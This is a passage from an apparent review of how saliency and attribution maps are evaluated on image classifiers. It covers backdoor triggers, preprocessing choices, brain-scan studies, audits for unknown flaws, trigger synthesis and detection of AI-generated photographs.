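where $\tau$ is a small tolerance. For a trigger in a fixed position, averaging the differences over many photographs avoids gaps where a photograph happens to match the trigger's colour.

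If the attack success rate falls from 99% to 20% after compression, low localisation scores on the compressed images are not evidence against the attribution methods. The experimenter can retrain the network with compression included, but it may then learn a coarser version of the pattern.

### When preparation changes what the network learns

Skull-stripping blacks out everything in a head scan except the brain. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) tested how it affects a classifier in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*. They took 990 scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, and prepared them in eight ways. Half of the versions kept the skull. Some versions kept the grey levels, while others turned every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) black or white, which erased the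 tissue's texture. They trained the same small network up to 30 times on each version.

| Scans | Accuracy with skull | Accuracy without skull |
|---|---|---|
| Grey levels | 71% | 82% |
| Black and white, low threshold | about 63% | 78% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 73% | 80% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78% | 82% |

When the skull was removed from the scans, networks trained on black-and-white versions did nearly as well as those trained on grey ones, so the shape of the brain is enough for this level of accuracy. The networks trained on grey scans may still have used texture, because a new network may use information that the original one didn't, as with retraining after deletion.

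Tinauer and colleagues therefore also compared LRP maps. Maps from networks trained on grey, skull-stripped scans correlated at 0.51 to 0.58 with maps from networks trained on black-and-white, skull-stripped scans, but only at 0.08 to 0.23 with maps from networks trained on scans that kept the skull. The maps from networks trained on skull-stripped scans mostly highlighted the edge of the brain, and the researchers concluded that skull-stripping had given these networks an artificial cue.

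The maps are weaker evidence than the accuracies. The LRP rule they used assigns relevance according to each input's contribution, and a voxel with value zero contributes nothing, so blacking out the skull removes it from the map whatever the network has learned. Siegel and colleagues also tested a closely related LRP variant on brain scans, and in 15% to 99% of cases, depending on the task, it strongly highlighted regions irrelevant to the prediction. They suspect that LRP tends to highlight high-contrast borders, so some of the emphasis on the brain's edge may come from the method.

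It is also debatable whether this is a shortcut. Brain shrinkage is a real sign of Alzheimer's disease and is partly visible in the brain's outline. The high threshold raised accuracy to 78% even with the skull in place, which suggests that the networks benefited from sharp boundaries however they arose.

An evaluator comparing two ways of preparing backdoored images should train several networks with each. The evaluator can then restore the trigger piece by piece to check whether both sets of networks depend on the same part of it. If they do, any remaining difference in localisation probably comes from the maps.

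### Signed or absolute values, logits or probabilities

After computing the maps, the evaluator must decide how to handle negative values and which output the maps should explain. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of both choices on backdoored networks. For each map, they restored as many pixels as the trigger contained, then recorded the remaining attack success rate and the share of the trigger that the map had found. The table groups their results by type of method. FullGrad adds contributions from the network's biases to those from its gradients.

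| Methods | Signed or absolute values | Logits or probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, FullGrad | little effect on Grad-CAM, mixed for FullGrad | probabilities tended to work better |
| Input gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Grad-CAM | absolute better on all three datasets | logits located the trigger better, but attack success rates were mixed |
| Integrated gradients and relatives | absolute values helped less on darker images | logits worked better |

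The result for gradients makes sense, because even a pixel that supports the target class can have a negative gradient. Grad-CAM normally discards negative values, so Yang and colleagues removed that step to allow the comparison. They explain the result for integrated gradients by suggesting that dark images lie closer to the black reference, so the gradients have less room to fluctuate between the two.

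The derivative of the softmax function helps explain the difference between logits and probabilities. For target class $t$,

$$\frac{\partial P_t}{\partial x} = P_t\left(\frac{\partial S_t}{\partial x} - \sum_j P_j\frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x}\right)$$

The same formula applies to Grad-CAM's feature maps. Suppose a feature map responds to edges of any kind, and every class's logit has a gradient of 2 with respect to it. Grad-CAM gives the map a weight of 2 when explaining the logit but zero when explaining the probability, because the probabilities add up to one, so the two terms in the formula cancel. This fits Yang and colleagues' view that using probabilities helps these methods pick out what is distinctive about a class.

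The gradient of a probability becomes very small when the network is very confident. With two classes, it contains the factor $P_t(1-P_t)$, which is about 0.01 at 99% confidence and 0.0001 at 99.99%. This factor doesn't change the ranking of pixels within a gradient map, but it can make comparisons of raw values between images meaningless.

Yang and colleagues found that the choice of output mattered less when there were more classes, and attributed this to the softmax function. But their datasets also differ in image size and content, so the number of classes may not be the reason.

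The main comparison used absolute values only for the gradient methods, and probabilities only for Grad-CAM and FullGrad. The same benchmark was used to choose these settings and then to rank the methods, so, as with tuned thresholds, the ranking shows each type of method close to its best.

Apparent differences between methods can also come from the layer at which each is applied. Grad-CAM usually explains only what happens after the last convolutional layer, while integrated gradients explains the whole network. Rao and colleagues treated the early layers as preprocessing and applied every method to the output of the same layer, and the differences between some methods essentially vanished. Grad-CAM's advantage on large objects therefore doesn't prove that its formula is better, although users will still see the maps from its usual layer.

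### Smoothing the map

Rao and colleagues also found that smoothing the maps from integrated gradients clearly improved localisation in tests on grids of photographs, though the benefit differed considerably between architectures.

One likely reason that averaging neighbouring pixels raises the score is that positive and negative noise cancel. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct cell of the grid. Suppose the values in the correct cell alternate between +3 and −1, while those in the other three cells alternate between +2 and −2. The correct cell's share is 3/(3 + 2 + 2 + 2), or 0.33. Averaging neighbouring pixels first leaves +1 in the correct cell and 0 elsewhere, so the share rises to 1. If the evaluator discards the negative values before averaging, the cells have averages of 1.5, 1, 1 and 1, and the share stays at 0.33. Papers should report the order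 of these two steps because it changes the result.

Smoothing also spreads attribution beyond the feature. The 3 × 3 average from the earlier example would reduce the relevance mass of a perfect map to 0.60 for a 3 × 3 trigger but only to 0.97 for a 40 × 40 one. A filter that improves scores on large triggers may therefore lower them on small ones.

Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, tried 16 smoothing filter widths from 1 to 32 mm, and no smoothing. They trained networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease and compared the average maps with a reference map combining 77 earlier analyses of where the disease shrinks the brain. They scored the overlap with the Dice coefficient, $2|D\cap T|/(|D|+|T|)$, which is similar to IoU but somewhat more lenient. They also planted a known signal by brightening the hippocampus, a small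 structure deep in the brain, in half of 10,000 images made from the scans of 250 healthy people.

| Method | Alzheimer's: best Dice | Best filter width | Planted signal: best Dice | Best filter width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.550 | 4 mm | 0.804 | none |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.540 | 8 mm | 0.763 | none |
| LRP | 0.502 | 7 mm | 0.766 | none |

The best smoothing width seems to depend more on the reference map than on the network. The Alzheimer's reference was blurred because the procedure that combines earlier studies spreads each reported location into a smooth blob. The hippocampus mask had sharp edges, and smoothing didn't help there. In a second planted dataset, made from a single person's scan, a width of 1 mm was best for all three methods.

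Smoothing also affected the scores more than the choice of method did. It changed the Alzheimer's scores by up to 0.19 for integrated gradients and 0.16 for Guided Grad-CAM, while the two methods' best scores differ by only 0.01. If those changes are relative to the unsmoothed maps, Guided Grad-CAM would have come first without smoothing (0.38 against 0.36). Wang and colleagues also picked the smoothing widths and thresholds that gave the best agreement with the reference, so the scores are somewhat optimistic.

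### Smoothing and wider masks in brain imaging

Siegel and colleagues ran a larger test, using scans from about 45,000 people. Most of their networks predicted a number instead of a class, such as the volume or thickness of one brain region, after a statistical correction removed what the region shares with the rest of the brain. To check that the signal was local, they blacked out the region and retrained the network. For the caudate, a structure deep in the brain, the share of variance that the network could predict fell from 0.88 to 0.03. The result was less clear for the brain stem, where the share fell from 0.77 to 0.31.

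They took absolute values, smoothed each map with a 4 mm filter, and kept only the top 1% of values. For the regional measurements, they widened the masks by 2 mm because a network that estimates a region's volume has to use its boundary. They did not widen the masks for lesions, which differ from the surrounding tissue mainly in brightness. Across eight measurements, SmoothGrad ranked the correct region among its top three in at least 99% of cases, compared with 0% to 84% for Grad-CAM.

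Widening a mask makes the test more lenient, especially for small features. Adding 3 pixels on every side increases the mask area by 32% for a 40 × 40 trigger but makes it nine times as large for a 3 × 3 trigger, and a random map's expected relevance mass rises in the same proportion. Random maps and edge detectors should therefore go through the same smoothing and be scored against the same widened mask as the real maps.

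Some attribution outside the mask may also be faithful in this study, because the corrected measurement describes a region relative to the rest of the brain, and voxels elsewhere can therefore act as suppressor variables. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this but, like Haufe and colleagues, want maps to prioritize regions directly related to the target.

They repeated the comparison on ImageNet photographs, and the ranking reversed. LRP and Grad-CAM did well, while SmoothGrad did worse. They conclude that LRP and Grad-CAM suit photographs but not brain scans. They may be right, but they also processed the maps differently. They summed the colour channels and discarded negative values for the photographs, but took absolute values for the brain scans. Yang and colleagues found that gradient methods, including SmoothGrad, consistently needed absolute values to find triggers, so discarding negative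 values could explain part of SmoothGrad's drop. Scoring both sets of maps under both kinds of processing would show how much.

### Settings to fix and report

An evaluator should fix the following settings before looking at any scores, or tune them on separate images and networks, and should report them all:

- the order of stamping, resizing, cropping, compression and random augmentation, in training and in testing
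- the resizing method, the compression quality, and the trigger's size in pixels when it reaches the network
- the attack success rate on fully preprocessed images
- how the mask was made, and whether it went through the same steps as the image
- the range of pixel values and the normalisation constants
- the reference image or fill colour, described as it looks before normalisation
- whether the map explains a logit or a probability, for which class and at which layer
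- how the colour channels were merged, and whether this happened before or after taking absolute values or discarding negative ones
- the width of any smoothing filter in pixels, and its place in the sequence
- how the map was enlarged, rescaled and thresholded
- any widening of the mask, with the scores of random maps and edge detectors under the same settings

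## Whether a good score helps someone find an unknown flaw

In a benchmark, the evaluator has images that contain the trigger and knows the target class and which part of each image the map should highlight. An auditor who receives a finished network has none of this information. Suppose a flaw affects one image in 3,000, the rate at which Casper and colleagues planted some of their triggers. An auditor who inspected maps for 100 random images would have a 3% chance of including at least one affected image, and would need about 6,900 images for a 90% chance. If the trigger never occurs in the auditor's images, inspecting more of them doesn't help.

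### Artefacts the user does not expect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether saliency maps help someone find a flaw they don't already know about. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to one class of images. The images were hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds.

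The measure used to check that a network relied on an artefact was nearly the same as the attack success rate. Networks that scored above 85% counted as flawed, and networks that scored below 10% for every artefact and class counted as normal.

They compared maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for two identical images. On their scale, 0.2–0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 moderate and anything above 0.75 high. The table shows results for bone age. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored about the same as the input gradient.

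| Maps compared | Tag, input gradient | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, input gradient | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network and correct map, artefact present | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Flawed and normal network, artefact absent | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Flawed and normal network, artefact present | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The first row is the usual benchmark. The maps revealed the tag but not the blur, for which no method scored above 0.35 on any of the three datasets.

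The second row is closer to the auditor's position, since the images don't contain the artefact. If the two networks' maps look alike, the auditor gets no warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown artefact. The figures support this for guided backpropagation. For input gradients, however, the similarity was 0.37, which is weak on their own scale, so the two networks' maps did differ. That difference is hard to interpret without knowing how much the maps of two normal networks differ, and an auditor usually has no normal network to compare with.

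The third row covers false alarms, where a normal network's map also highlights the tag. The normal networks' input-gradient maps were compared with the map that would be correct for a flawed network. They scored 0.56 on the tagged X-rays, not far below the flawed networks' 0.65, and 0.76 on the dog photographs, slightly above the flawed networks' 0.71. Clark and colleagues later found similar results with watermarks.

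Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. With no explanations and no warning about possible artefacts, people gave both the normal and the flawed network a median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad maps, the flawed network's median fell to 3 while the normal one's stayed at 4. The maps may therefore have made people a little warier of the flawed network, but its median rating was still in the middle of the scale rather than at the low end.

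Warning people about artefacts did not lower the median of 3. The only group that rejected the flawed network, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV. TCAV measures how sensitive a network is to a concept that the user names, such as stripes, so it can't help someone who doesn't think to test for that concept.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps do contain the information needed to detect a flaw. They replaced the human user with a second classifier, which takes a map as input and predicts whether the network behind it is flawed. The score is this classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means the maps did not help it.

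For each of three artefacts (a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 flawed and 100 clean networks to name shapes. They trained the second classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30 of each. The table shows its accuracy with integrated gradients maps on two datasets, dSprites (flat white shapes) and 3dshapes (rendered solid objects).

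| Images used for the maps | dSprites: square | Stripe | Noise | 3dshapes: square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Artefact's class, artefact absent | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Other classes, artefact absent | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

It was possible to tell from the maps which networks were flawed, even on images from unrelated classes that did not contain the artefact. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person could have used to do this.

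They also criticise the similarity measures. In a test with artificial maps, pure noise scored 0.97 against the correct map, and an ideal explanation scored 1.00. A fixed scale from weak to high similarity is therefore unreliable, because the values depend heavily on the kind of maps compared.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues found that people could not use the maps to reject a flawed network, and Cardozo and colleagues agree that people often cannot see the information in them. The studies disagree about whether maps of unaffected images carry any information, and on that point the evidence favours Cardozo and colleagues, at least for simple shapes.

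But the artefact was not really unknown, because the second classifier had been trained on 70 networks with exactly that flaw, a collection no auditor would have. The classifier's near-perfect accuracy on unrelated images also makes it unclear what it detected. Training on altered images might change something general about a network's maps, such as their overall strength, and the classifier could then detect a difference without identifying the flaw. A test closer to an audit would train the second classifier on networks with squares and stripes and then try it on networks with noise.

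### Spotting an abnormal network

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, supplied the comparison between normal networks that Adebayo and colleagues' measure lacks. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50s that differed only in their random seeds, and compared 24 abnormal ones with them. If $z$ is the map from the network under test, $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the normal networks' maps of the same image, and $d$ is a measure of how different two pictures look to people, the anomaly score is

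$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d(z,z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i,z_j)}$$

A score of 1.2 means the map differs from the normal maps 20% more than those maps differ from one another. A method detected a network if that network's average score over 50 ordinary photographs was higher than that of every normal network.

Ten of the 24 networks had unusual training, such as heavy noise on every image, which clearly lowered their accuracy in most cases. The methods detected nearly all of these, but an accuracy test would also have detected most of them. The other 14 mostly behaved normally on ordinary images, and the table shows how many of those 14 each method detected. Caricatures are synthesised pictures that exaggerate what a layer of the network responds to in a photograph.

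| Method | Backdoor (6 networks) | Class number printed on training images (4) | One class missing from training (3) | Faces blurred in training (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A thirteenth normal network would have roughly a 1 in 13 chance of scoring higher than the other twelve, so a single detection is weak evidence of a flaw. Integrated gradients detected every network that relied on printed numbers but almost none with a backdoor. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't know in advance which method could detect it.

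Denain and Steinhardt also report that saliency methods "localise" backdoors very well, whereas Lin and colleagues found that most methods don't. The word has different meanings in the two studies. Lin and colleagues tested whether the map marks the trigger's pixels. Denain and Steinhardt mixed 40 ordinary photographs with 40 that contained the trigger and tested whether the triggered ones had higher anomaly scores. For the four saliency methods, the probability that a triggered image outscored an ordinary one was between 0.94 and 1.00. A map that highlighted the wrong corner would fail the first test but pass the second, as long as the normal networks' maps didn't highlight that corner too.

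Another reason the second test is easy is that each map explained whichever class its own network predicted. On a triggered photograph of a dog, the backdoored network's map explained the target class while the normal networks' maps explained "dog", so one would expect the maps to differ. An auditor with 12 normal networks could find the same images by comparing the predicted labels alone.

Denain and Steinhardt mention the difference in definition and also suggest that Lin and colleagues used more sophisticated attacks. The second explanation is doubtful because half of Lin and colleagues' networks had a plain grey square as their trigger. Also, three of Denain and Steinhardt's six backdoors were unusually strong, with 30% to 50% of the training images poisoned.

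Denain and Steinhardt made their tests easy on purpose. They treat a failure as strong evidence against a method and a pass as weak evidence for it.

### Synthesising the trigger instead

Casper and colleagues have a more basic objection to saliency maps. A map explains the network's response to an image the user already has, so it can't reveal a trigger that appears in none of the user's images. If the user does have images that set off the flaw, the network's errors on them may be just as informative as the maps.

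Their alternative is feature synthesis, in which a program creates the trigger, much as Neural Cleanse searches for patterns that activate a backdoor. Patches made this way often look like noise. The best method in their comparison instead adjusts the internal values of an image generator to make the patch look more like a real object.

Casper and colleagues tested nine synthesis methods on 12 triggers: four pasted pictures, four image styles and four everyday objects. They showed people ten synthesised images per trigger and asked them to pick the real trigger from eight options. Each method had its own group of 100 people, and another group saw the images from all nine methods together.

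Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People using the best method were right 47% of the time, and those using all nine methods together were right 49% of the time. The weakest methods were no better than guessing. With the best method, people were right on average 80% of the time for object triggers, 51% for pasted pictures and 12% for styles.

These results are encouraging for an auditor, who would need no image of the trigger. But the study gave the programs the target class and, if a trigger worked only on photographs of one class, that class as well. An auditor of an ImageNet network might have to search 1,000 classes and would have no list of eight options to choose from.

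Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis achieves more than saliency maps while needing less. But their survey did not include saliency maps, and a map that outlines a smiley poorly might still let someone identify it at once. For a fair comparison, people would need to answer the same question about both kinds of picture.

A later contest removed the list of options for part of the task. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that two of the five entries correctly named all four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of the two trained an image generator to produce patches. The other measured the network's sensitivity to a long list of words and kept those to which a clean network was less sensitive. Style triggers remained hard to find.

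### When flawed images are in the data

Many real flaws leave traces in the available images. For example, plasters appear more often in photographs of harmless skin lesions than in photographs of melanoma, so a network can learn to treat a plaster as a sign that a lesion is harmless. In such cases, a saliency map can draw attention to something a person would otherwise overlook.

Finding an unknown flaw is difficult because someone has to choose which of thousands of maps to look at. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that group similar maps automatically and show a person the unusual groups. One such method exposed a classifier that recognised horses by a watermark on the photographs. These methods can find a watermark that nobody suspected, but only if enough images contain one to form a group.

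Once a person has recognised an artefact in a few images, Pahde and colleagues train a simple linear classifier on the network's internal activations to tell those images from others. They rank the whole dataset by the classifier's output, so that the person can check the most likely images first and improve the classifier with each correction. The grouping works for plasters and rulers, which have a definite place in the image. It is much less suited to a slight colour shift from a different scanner, just as saliency maps did poorly on Adebayo and colleagues' blurred backgrounds.

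A classifier can also make mistakes because an image lacks a feature it learned to rely on. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training photographs of sheep. The model then often labelled sheep without the square as cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in such an image, so a user could not have learned about the square from the map.

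Bacha and George instead looked for the training images with the most influence on the mistake. They measured influence by comparing how the test image and each training image would change the network's weights, then computed which of the training image's pixels this influence depended on. The resulting map highlighted the red square. An ordinary saliency map of a training photograph, such as one made with Grad-CAM, might have revealed the square too, but Bacha and George show Grad-CAM only on the test image. Both methods require the auditor to have the training data.

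*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) automates the search by removing parts of each image one at a time and flagging the image if the important parts lie outside a box around the object. The method needs a box for every image, and it would miss a false cue on the object itself.

*UNBOX* (2026) combines saliency maps with image synthesis. It generates images that a classifier confidently assigns to a class, then examines them with Grad-CAM maps and descriptive words. Casper and colleagues' first objection no longer applies because the auditor needs no training images, but the result now depends on the generator producing the cue.

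### Heatmaps as evidence that a photograph is fake

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (July 2026), Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues studied a practical use for saliency maps. Online shops approve refunds based on customers' photographs, which AI can now forge. They trained a detector of AI-generated review photographs and asked whether a heatmap could justify the detector's classification to a moderator.

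The detector had an unplanned flaw. It scored 0.9999 out of 1 on photographs of products it had never seen, which made the researchers suspicious. The real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. When the researchers converted the generated test images to WebP, the score fell to 0.73. After they retrained the detector with the generated images converted, it gave generated JPEGs a median probability of 0.0004 of being fake. Converting the real and generated images in the same way largely solved the problem. The researchers found both flaws by changing the file format, without using saliency maps.

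The test of the maps used 368 photographs in which an AI tool had inserted an object or repainted a region. Each photograph had a mask of the area the tool was asked to change. These masks are a weaker ground truth than a trigger, because nobody had made the detector rely on the edits. One editing tool also changed many pixels outside the mask.

They ran a deletion test with blurring and compared how far the detector's score fell for each map with how far it fell for a random map. They also used a bright spot in the centre and an edge detector as controls. With the first repaired detector, no map did measurably better than the random one. That detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, so its score had little room to fall.

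With the final detector, 12 of 15 attribution methods beat the random map on 200 edited photographs, and 8 of 15 did so on 60 fully generated images. The table shows some results for the edited photographs. Average precision is the area under the precision–recall curve for the edited pixels. The region ensemble, the researchers' own method, combines three maps based on superpixels or patches.

| Map | Extra fall in score compared with random | Average precision | Pointing game |
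|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Region ensemble | 0.155 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Centre spot | 0.037 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Edge detector | 0.015 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Random | 0 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The figures of 0.037 or less in the first column are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Occlusion found regions that affected the detector but outlined the edits poorly. The centre spot, which doesn't use the detector, outlined them about as well as the best method. A moderator who judged the maps by how neatly they covered the edited object could therefore easily trust the wrong one.

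Kuturin and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a faithful explanation. Beating a random map is a minimum requirement, and they tested the final detector only by blurring. On the earlier detector, replacing regions with an average colour instead of blurring them reversed the sign of the result for the superpixel methods. They also did not test the maps with moderators, so nobody knows yet whether such a heatmap would improve decisions about refunds.
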